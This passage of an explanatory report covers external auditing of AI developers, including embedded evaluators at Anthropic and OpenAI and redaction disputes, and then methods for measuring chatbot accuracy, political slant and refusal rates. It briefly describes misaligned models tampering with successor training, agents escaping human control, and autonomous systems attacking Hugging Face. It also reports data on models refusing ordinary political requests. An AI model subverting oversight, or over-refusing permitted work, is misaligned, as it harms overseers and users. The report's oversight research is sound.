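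Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, but any question they send to a model normally passes through the developer's computers. One solution is a *secure enclave*, a sealed-off part of a computer that can run the developer's model on the auditor's questions without either side seeing the other's input, and that releases only the agreed result. Another is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a particular model achieved a particular score while keeping the model secret.

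These tools are not yet ready for routine use. Charnock and colleagues write that the tools probably need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. For now, both sides rely mostly on contracts, ordinary security and trust.

Attackers target assessors too. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents from earlier that year. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. The stolen key would have been a much more serious loss if it had given access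 to a model without safeguards. Companies therefore have reason to limit what they share, even with assessors they trust.

Access also takes up the developer's staff time. Someone has to negotiate the terms, set up the accounts and answer questions, and few companies have people with experience of this. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee as a liaison and using standard terms, such as those of the AI Evaluator Forum, so that each assessment does not begin with a new negotiation. AVERI hopes to learn by running pilot audits. Brundage described the goal of these planned audits as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", meaning that AVERI would try to show that such an audit can work and leave it to others to carry out audits in large numbers.

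### The pledges of September 2026

Bringing the assessor into the company's offices solves some of these problems, because the secrets stay there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) mainly argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might, for instance, tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do when they see something worrying. Testing the finished model reveals little about these procedures or the risks during internal use. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

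METR had already begun to assess companies instead of individual models. Four companies shared models and information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones, and also drew on a recent exercise in which embedded testers attacked a company's defences. It organised the evidence around whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model, which removes some of the pressure of a launch date.

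The issue gained wider attention in the summer, when autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). He also committed Anthropic to stronger assessment by outsiders, who would work inside the company with an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day, under which independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

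Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it made the arrangement because it could not publish all the evidence on safety, which is also the reason Brundage and colleagues give for audits. It said that evaluators should have expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

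Anthropic's terms with METR, described in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, come close to the pledge. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

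Access does not guarantee a good assessment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

Two months after Altman's pledge, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as a pilot. The table compares them with Anthropic's agreement with METR.

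| Company and assessor | Team or duration | Subject | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people | Models, safety practices and risk management | Redactions only in categories agreed in advance |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what staff say |
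| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments | Misbehaviour during training, then the monitoring systems | The first phase covers a single training run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers who study model internals | Monitoring and debugging training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

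An evaluator with two weeks and API access could do almost none of the work planned for these investigations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan to follow models through training, testing and internal use. Apollo will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

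The agreements still fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff will see a few models, selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

Assessors also have limited contact with staff. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably discourage an employee with a safety complaint. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they could see what staff tell each other when no assessor is questioning them.

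Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but regards the terms as a retreat. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

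Responding to critics, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and request an official statement about something they have learned informally. There is a reasonable case for starting with narrow projects, since a company that has never hosted outside inspectors may not know which of its systems it can safely open. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms. If that assessment is no broader, the explanation that the first was only a pilot will be much less convincing.

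The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend as a first step. The argument for embedding evaluators was largely that dangers can arise before release. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but it can tell the public only about released ones. If it found something alarming in the internal model, its full report would go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee could act on the finding, but the public version of the report would omit it.

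### The risk of capture

Evaluators who spend a long time inside a company risk capture, meaning they gradually adopt the outlook of the people they inspect. After months of sharing an office with friendly, capable engineers, they may find the engineers' explanations more convincing than an outsider would. Evaluators who depend on the company inviting them back also have a reason to soften criticism in their current report.

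Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison shows that inspectors can work on site for years without halting business. But bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot decline to renew their visit. Embedded evaluators need the developer's permission to be there. OpenAI, for example, reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team before the pilot, officially to screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

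Goodfire is the clearest case of mixed roles. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models' safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but the public should treat the company as a supplier to OpenAI and look to the other three for independent findings.

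OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which usually restrict people from moving straight from inspecting a company to working for it. Transluce will also report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. These rules would expose a company that obstructs its assessors, but they would help less if an assessor stopped asking awkward questions, because there would be no refusals to report. Assessors working on overlapping questions might notice what one of them had missed, but OpenAI's pilot gives each a different subject.

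### Control over what assessors publish

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and their review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

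A right a company never uses can still affect a report, because the authors know about it while they write. Later agreements limit this right or make its use visible. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee has said.

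The rule on employees' statements has a sensible purpose, since an employee's casual remark may be wrong and would look like an admission by the company if published. The rule also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that is not in any document. Suppose an engineer says that the team felt pressure to ignore a warning. If OpenAI will not confirm this and nobody wrote it down, Apollo can report that OpenAI withheld confirmation, but not what the engineer said.

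### METR's assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed example of redaction so far is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic paid no fee but let METR use its models for free, which METR did mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, but METR had sole control over its own methods and conclusions.

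METR's main estimate of a doubling rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The public numbers alone therefore support an acceleration more firmly than a doubling.

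METR also had to work out what had caused the acceleration. Brinsa reports that it confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, though it was far from certain. In informal Slack polls, staff reported on average that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, and they measured individual speed rather than overall progress. An engineer who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for the results, and may find that none was worth running.

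Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further. This is a serious gap because readers can see METR's conclusion that progress has sped up but cannot check most of the evidence on whether it will keep speeding up.

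METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything from the report and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. The report opens with a summary of the redactions, and a table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR states that the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions.

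This shows readers where the public argument is incomplete, but not how strong the missing part is. Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that a stronger case lies behind the redactions. METR was more guarded. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them, so the hidden material may not settle the question.

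Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, Brinsa reports. This position is consistent for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, since publishing ways to speed up research would have the opposite effect. But the same reasoning could justify hiding almost anything of commercial value, and outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction prevents a dangerous race or only protects a lead. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

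The narrower terms that Anthropic announced in October might have produced a fuller report. They limit redactions to categories agreed in advance, whereas the terms for the acceleration study allowed redaction of any non-public information. It is unclear how much difference this would have made, because one category is model architecture and the others, if read broadly, might cover many of the same details.

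Another option is to share the full report confidentially with people who have a duty to judge the risk and no use for trade secrets. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy. Anthropic declined, saying that public disclosure could help other developers. In a letter of 4 December 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted the case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public but argued that this did not rule out sharing it confidentially with a parliamentary committee. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

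## Measuring what chatbots tell people, and tracking it over time

Measuring what chatbots tell people is hard mainly because researchers have to turn thousands of answers into a score. They mostly measure the answers' accuracy, their political leaning, and how often a model refuses to answer.

### Factual accuracy

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" and "Can Trump run for a third term?" The German broadcaster DW (2025) reported that journalists judged about 3,000 answers against their own knowledge and sources, without knowing which assistant had written them.

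The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31%, for example when an assistant attributed a wrong claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. Only 20% had major accuracy problems, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since chatbots compete with them for audiences. Hiding the assistants' names stopped the journalists from favouring one company over another, but they could still have been too strict with all four.

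NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, runs a harder test: it counts how often chatbots repeat claims it already knows are false. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. For each falsehood, they asked a neutral question and a leading question that assumed it was true. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 24% of their answers in English and 33% in Mandarin. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence, but when asked in Mandarin, it answered yes and cited Chinese state media.

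Because every question concerned a known falsehood, these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. The results for single chatbots are also based on only 20 answers in each language, so Meta AI's increase from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin means five false answers instead of two. The overall gap is more reliable because it pools 220 answers per language, but those answers all concern the same ten claims. The choice of claims matters a good deal, because the chatbots repeated 35% of the falsehoods about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West.

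The choice of test can change which chatbot looks best. In the broadcasters' study, Gemini did worst by far, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. In NewsGuard's audit of August 2025, it repeated falsehoods in 17% of its answers, compared with an average of 35% for ten leading chatbots, according to TechBriefly (2025). A chatbot can reject a false claim and still cite its sources badly, so a monitoring body should publish separate scores for repeating falsehoods and for sourcing. It should also name the chatbots, because people choosing one cannot use an industry average. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends reporting only totals, arguing that naming a worst performer would distract from an industry-wide problem, but its audits of August 2025 and July 2026 did name each chatbot.

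These error rates are easier to judge against what people would have found without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July, in which they asked six chatbots and four search engines about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they failed to challenge a falsehood less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links. The comparison with chatbots was probably fair to the search engines, because a page of results passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, and a user might never click that link.

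NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were unlike those people normally ask. The objection about context is reasonable for users who read to the end, but many stop after the first paragraph. NPR classed mixed answers as "muddled", and publishing their share separately would let readers decide how much weight to give a late caveat.

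After NPR shared the questions that Microsoft's Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said that some of its answers had changed too. If testers asked the same questions again, the products would look better even if nothing else about them had improved. A standing body would therefore need to keep some of its questions secret and replace them regularly.

An answer can also mislead without containing a false statement. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get their facts right but subtly legitimise conspiracy theories because they handle context badly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tries to catch more of these failures by scoring answers on five criteria, including accuracy, consistency and openness about uncertainty. Its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions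 every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were reliable, but several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, so an answer that a fact-checker in England might have passed would have given a reader in Scotland the wrong rule.

### Political slant

No evidence can settle whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, so the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant on such questions by asking the public. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and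 Democrats in those of seven. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports that Grok ranked as the most left-leaning of the major models in a later round, which covered models released by late summer 2025. Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns Grok, had promised to make it politically neutral. This suggests that an owner's stated politics don't reliably predict how people will perceive a model's answers. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that raters saw as unslanted. In the original study, instructing many of the models to be neutral made their answers seem less biased.

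The score depends on who the raters are. An answer about healthcare that Americans see as left-wing might seem moderate to Swedes. Averages can also hide slant, because a model that leans left on immigration and right on taxes could score as neutral overall. The score does not measure truth either, and Hall told Harrison that people may not perceive a correct answer as neutral, and that neutral answers may favour the status quo. Surveys this large are too expensive to repeat often, and AI models cannot yet predict people's ratings accurately enough to replace the surveys.

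### Testing a company's claim to be even-handed

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of their own models' political bias in late 2025. Each company wrote a set of political prompts, ran them through its models and had an AI model grade the answers, which makes the tests easy to repeat after every update. OpenAI defined five kinds of bias. Anthropic aimed for "even-handedness" and released its test for others to use. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 also covered how often the model refused political requests and whether it offered opposing perspectives. Both companies considered how a model should respond when the user's question is slanted.

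Hall calls the tests thoughtful but objects that each company used its own model as the judge. A model that absorbed a political slant in training may fail to notice the same slant in an answer. Hall's group also found that AI grades of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans. Even if the grades were accurate, the public would have little reason to trust a company that marks its own work. (Hall discloses paid advisory work for Meta, on unrelated matters.)

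An outsider could rerun such a test on every company's models. The researchers would write requests in mirrored pairs, such as one for the best case for stricter gun laws and one for the best case for looser ones. They would send both versions to every model on the same days, through both the public chatbots and the API, because the two may use different instructions and filters. After removing the models' names, they would ask a politically balanced human panel which request in each pair got better help. AI models from several companies would grade the same answers, to check whether each model rates its own company's answers more highly. If a model did well on a company's published prompts but badly on new ones, the company might have tuned it to pass the test.

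Suppose there are 200 pairs. An even-handed model should give better help with the left-wing request in about 100 of them. If the panel prefers the response to the left-wing request in 130, that is strong evidence against the claim of even-handedness, because the result is more than four standard errors from an even split. A result of 108 could easily be due to chance. As with the audits of safety claims, the company and the researchers should agree on the threshold before anyone sees the results. They should also agree on what the company is claiming. According to Metaxa and Engler, Anthropic describes its goal as political even-handedness, whereas OpenAI emphasises objectivity, and a model could achieve one without the other.

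The mirrored test assumes that both requests deserve equally good answers. When they don't, neutrality and accuracy can conflict. A model that argued with equal confidence that the Holocaust did and did not happen would pass the test but misinform people. In February 2024 Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and Google quickly corrected it. Hall would expect neutrality where a question depends on values or the evidence is mixed, and a plain answer where the evidence is overwhelming. Metaxa and Engler doubt that the trade-off between neutrality and accuracy has an objective solution. They and Hall disagree most about who should decide that a question is settled. Hall would have outside bodies check how clearly each company explains its choices, rather than have experts impose one standard of truth.

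Some of the conflict disappears if researchers compare rates instead of counts. If a test has 60 false claims popular on the right and 40 popular on the left, a model that corrects 90% of each will correct the right 54 times and the left 36 times. Someone counting corrections would call the model biased, although its correction rate was the same for both sides. The method still depends on who picks the 100 claims and who decides that they are false, so the testers would have to publish both the list and their reasons.

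### Refusal rate

Refusals are easier to recognise than slant, and researchers can count them without deciding which answer would have been right. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) used refusals to examine whether models treat some governments more gently than others. The Board rules on disputed content on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta pays for it through an independent trust but had no role in the study. Researchers tested ten models in March 2026. They chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

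The researchers made seven kinds of request about four targets in each place, such as the president or the ruling party, and repeated each request five times. Across ten models, this came to 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable answer. Answers that dodged the task, such as a satirical poem that contained no criticism, also counted as refusals. People labelled 1,090 answers by hand, and the researchers used these to build automatic classifiers for the rest. In a separate sample of 390 answers, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

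When asked for a protest flyer or a critical poem, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others. These are averages, and the rates differed widely between models. The table gives the rates the Board reported for eight of the ten.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
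| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 was fairly reluctant to criticise anyone, while Llama 4 Maverick refused only when the target was in a restrictive place. Google's two models behaved quite differently, so a user could not have predicted their behaviour from the company's name alone. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused all five against Xi Jinping, in one case saying that it could not criticise "any other political leader" either.

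The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where such flyers are legal. If the results hold more widely, someone in Brisbane organising a protest against the Saudi government may get less help than someone organising one against the British government. But the study does not show that any government asked for this. The models may have learned the pattern from their training data, or from safety training meant to protect users. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% elsewhere. The Board warns, though, that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it behaved as it did. Legal risk also doesn't explain Taiwan's results well, since Taiwan has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate.

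A refusal rate does not show whether refusing was right. The models refused more than 90% of requests for material that satirised or justified violence against leaders, in both groups of countries, and many people would approve of those refusals. The rate also does not measure the quality of the answers a model gives. Models were equally willing to express political opinions about both groups of countries, but were more likely to say that people should support the governments of the permissive countries. The Board tested only in English and switched off the cloud providers' additional filters, so its figures describe the underlying models and may not match what users of a chatbot app see.

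### Why a single audit goes stale

In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the broadcasters' figure of 45%. Journalists had graded those answers in June and July 2025, according to a toolkit from the EBU and BBC. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in the BBC's first study, in February 2025, to 37% in the joint study, ASIS International reported. The joint study can't show whether that improvement continued, and the EBU (2025) called for continuous independent monitoring.

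Metaxa and Engler use the acronym DEEP for four properties that make chatbot audits go out of date: the models are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised.

*Dynamic* means that answers keep changing. A developer may update the model or its default instructions without announcing it, the web pages a chatbot consults may change, and the same model can answer the same question differently within a minute. Audit results can be out of date within a year. In NewsGuard's tests, Perplexity repeated none of the falsehoods in 2024 and 46% of them a year later, though Mistral's rate was 37% in both years (Euronews, 2025). An overall score can also stay the same while its parts change. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, found that one Gemini update left the model's total failure rate roughly unchanged but made some harms more common and others less common.

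Most AI answers disappear. Google's AI summary vanishes when the user closes the page, and so does a ChatGPT conversation if the user is not logged in. Companies may keep their own records, but researchers usually cannot see them.

Two services that use the same model may give different answers because developers embed models in larger products. One may filter what users ask or block some replies. A phone may run a smaller, less capable model than the one in the cloud. Testers therefore have to repeat any test of the model alone, like the Oversight Board's, on the products people use.

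Many chatbots now remember a user's job, location and earlier conversations and personalise their answers accordingly, so a researcher with a new account sees only the answers a new user would get. Monitors could create test accounts with different histories, but they would have to repeat their questions for each one. Answers also vary by language. The gap between NewsGuard's English and Mandarin results probably comes in part from state influence over what is published in Chinese.

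### AI Watchman

AI Watchman, the monitoring project that Metaxa helped create, is an example of continuous measurement. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues chose 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 from research on Chinese censorship. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on them and fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. They also translated the pages into Chinese.

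A program then sends every page to the models and instructs them to repeat it. In the published study, it queried GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek every two weeks because each round took about ten days. It checked OpenAI's separate moderation filter weekly. Metaxa and Engler now describe the project as running weekly. The program searches each reply for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat". If a GPT model rejects a page as too long, the program retries with a shorter version. A public website shows the refusal rate for each topic over time, and readers can open the individual replies.

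Asking a model to repeat a page keeps the question constant, so a change in the results must come from the model, its filters or chance. But the request is unusual, and a model that declines to recite a page about abortion might still discuss the subject freely. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals, although it repeated hundreds of longer pages. Average refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China. This fits Pan and Xu's finding, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, that models developed in China refuse substantially more often than others.

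Models can also withhold material without explicitly refusing. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia's text about Taiwan, it wrote instead that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 often offers a summary or leaves out the sensitive parts. AI Watchman does not count such replies in its refusal rate, so GPT-5 may appear more open than it is. Dai and colleagues built tools to detect these replies but found the process too slow for regular monitoring.

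The project's best-known findings are from 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, as Texas legislators were passing a bill that lets people sue suppliers of abortion pills. GPT-4.1's rate for abortion reached 30% a week later.

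These percentages reflect changes in only a few pages. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the rise for Israel was probably about four pages, and GPT-5's rise for abortion was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The program had also asked about each page only once per round. To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the control page, "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular monitoring had recorded no refusal for that page. The reruns make it likely that refusals on abortion had increased, but also show that asking only once can give the wrong result.

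The shifts do not show that OpenAI decided to restrict the subject, and OpenAI had announced no such change. Dai and colleagues say that the shifts could be random variation or a side effect of another update. On Israel, GPT-5 and the moderation filter did not become stricter when GPT-4.1 did, which is evidence against a company-wide policy, though OpenAI could have been testing a change on one model. GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their previous level after a week. Anyone who tracks hundreds of topics will see some of them jump in any month, and Israel and abortion are in the news so often that a jump will nearly always coincide with some event. An outside monitor can only establish when the answers changed and ask the company why, but an auditor with access to OpenAI's record of changes might be able to determine the cause.

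### How many questions a monitor has to ask

Suppose a model's true refusal rate on a topic is 20% and researchers ask 20 times, the midpoint of the 15 to 25 repeats that Metaxa and Engler recommend. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. The researchers could easily measure 10% one week and 30% the next even if the model hadn't changed.

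For this reason, monitors pool topics. Asking about 30 related topics 20 times each gives 600 answers and lowers the standard error to about 1.6 points, which is probably enough to detect a rise from 20% to 25%. But a pooled rate can miss a sharp change in a single topic, or two changes that cancel out. A sensible monitor would use the pooled rate to watch for broad shifts and rerun any topic that looks suspicious, as Dai and colleagues did. A hundred repeats would lower the standard error for one topic to 4 points.

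Running a panel of 300 topics 20 times a week in 3 languages on 6 models takes 300 × 20 × 3 × 6 = 108,000 queries a week, or about 5.6 million a year. It also produces 5,400 refusal rates a week, one for each combination of topic, language and model. If the monitor flagged every change so large that chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time, it would raise about 270 false alarms a week. With a threshold of 0.1%, it would raise about five, few enough for staff to investigate.

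A well-funded institution could afford the queries themselves, but most university groups could not. In 2025, one round of AI Watchman cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. 5.6 million queries would cost about $9,000 at DeepSeek's price per query and up to $380,000 at GPT-5's. Short questions would cost less than whole Wikipedia pages, though letting the models search the web could cost more.

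People would still have to check the results. Nobody can read 108,000 answers a week, so a program has to sort them, and even a good one makes mistakes. The Oversight Board's classifiers were wrong about 3% of the time. Errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison between refusal rates of 14% and 34%, but on AI Watchman's topics, where the models refuse only 1% to 4% of requests, they could outnumber the real refusals. If a program marked 4% of the answers as refusals and staff spent a minute on each, checking them would take two people most of their working week. Assessing accuracy and slant requires more expensive judges. For MJRC's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, which covers 15 countries, human experts scored the answers for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

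## Experiments that compare providers' effects on people

Scores for accuracy and slant measure what a chatbot writes, not how it affects readers, who may ignore a slanted answer or forget a correct one. Surveys of users can't isolate that effect either. If one company's users know less about an election than another's, its chatbot may have misinformed them, or it may have attracted people who knew less to begin with. An experiment that randomly assigns people to chatbots removes the second explanation, because the groups start out similar on average. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

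Randomly assigning people to chatbots can show whether a chatbot changes their views, but it reveals less about why. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine researchers who assign people to a rude chatbot to see how incivility affects attitudes to democracy. A therapist calms the exchange down, while an internet troll answers with an insult and the conversation gets worse. Both used the same chatbot, but their own traits helped to shape the conversation, and those traits may also shape their views of democracy. Researchers who compare the rude conversations with the civil ones are therefore also comparing different kinds of people. Similarly, an experiment could show that using one company's chatbot raised support for a tax, but not whether its tone or its choice of sources was responsible. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the tone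 or the sources as well.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade

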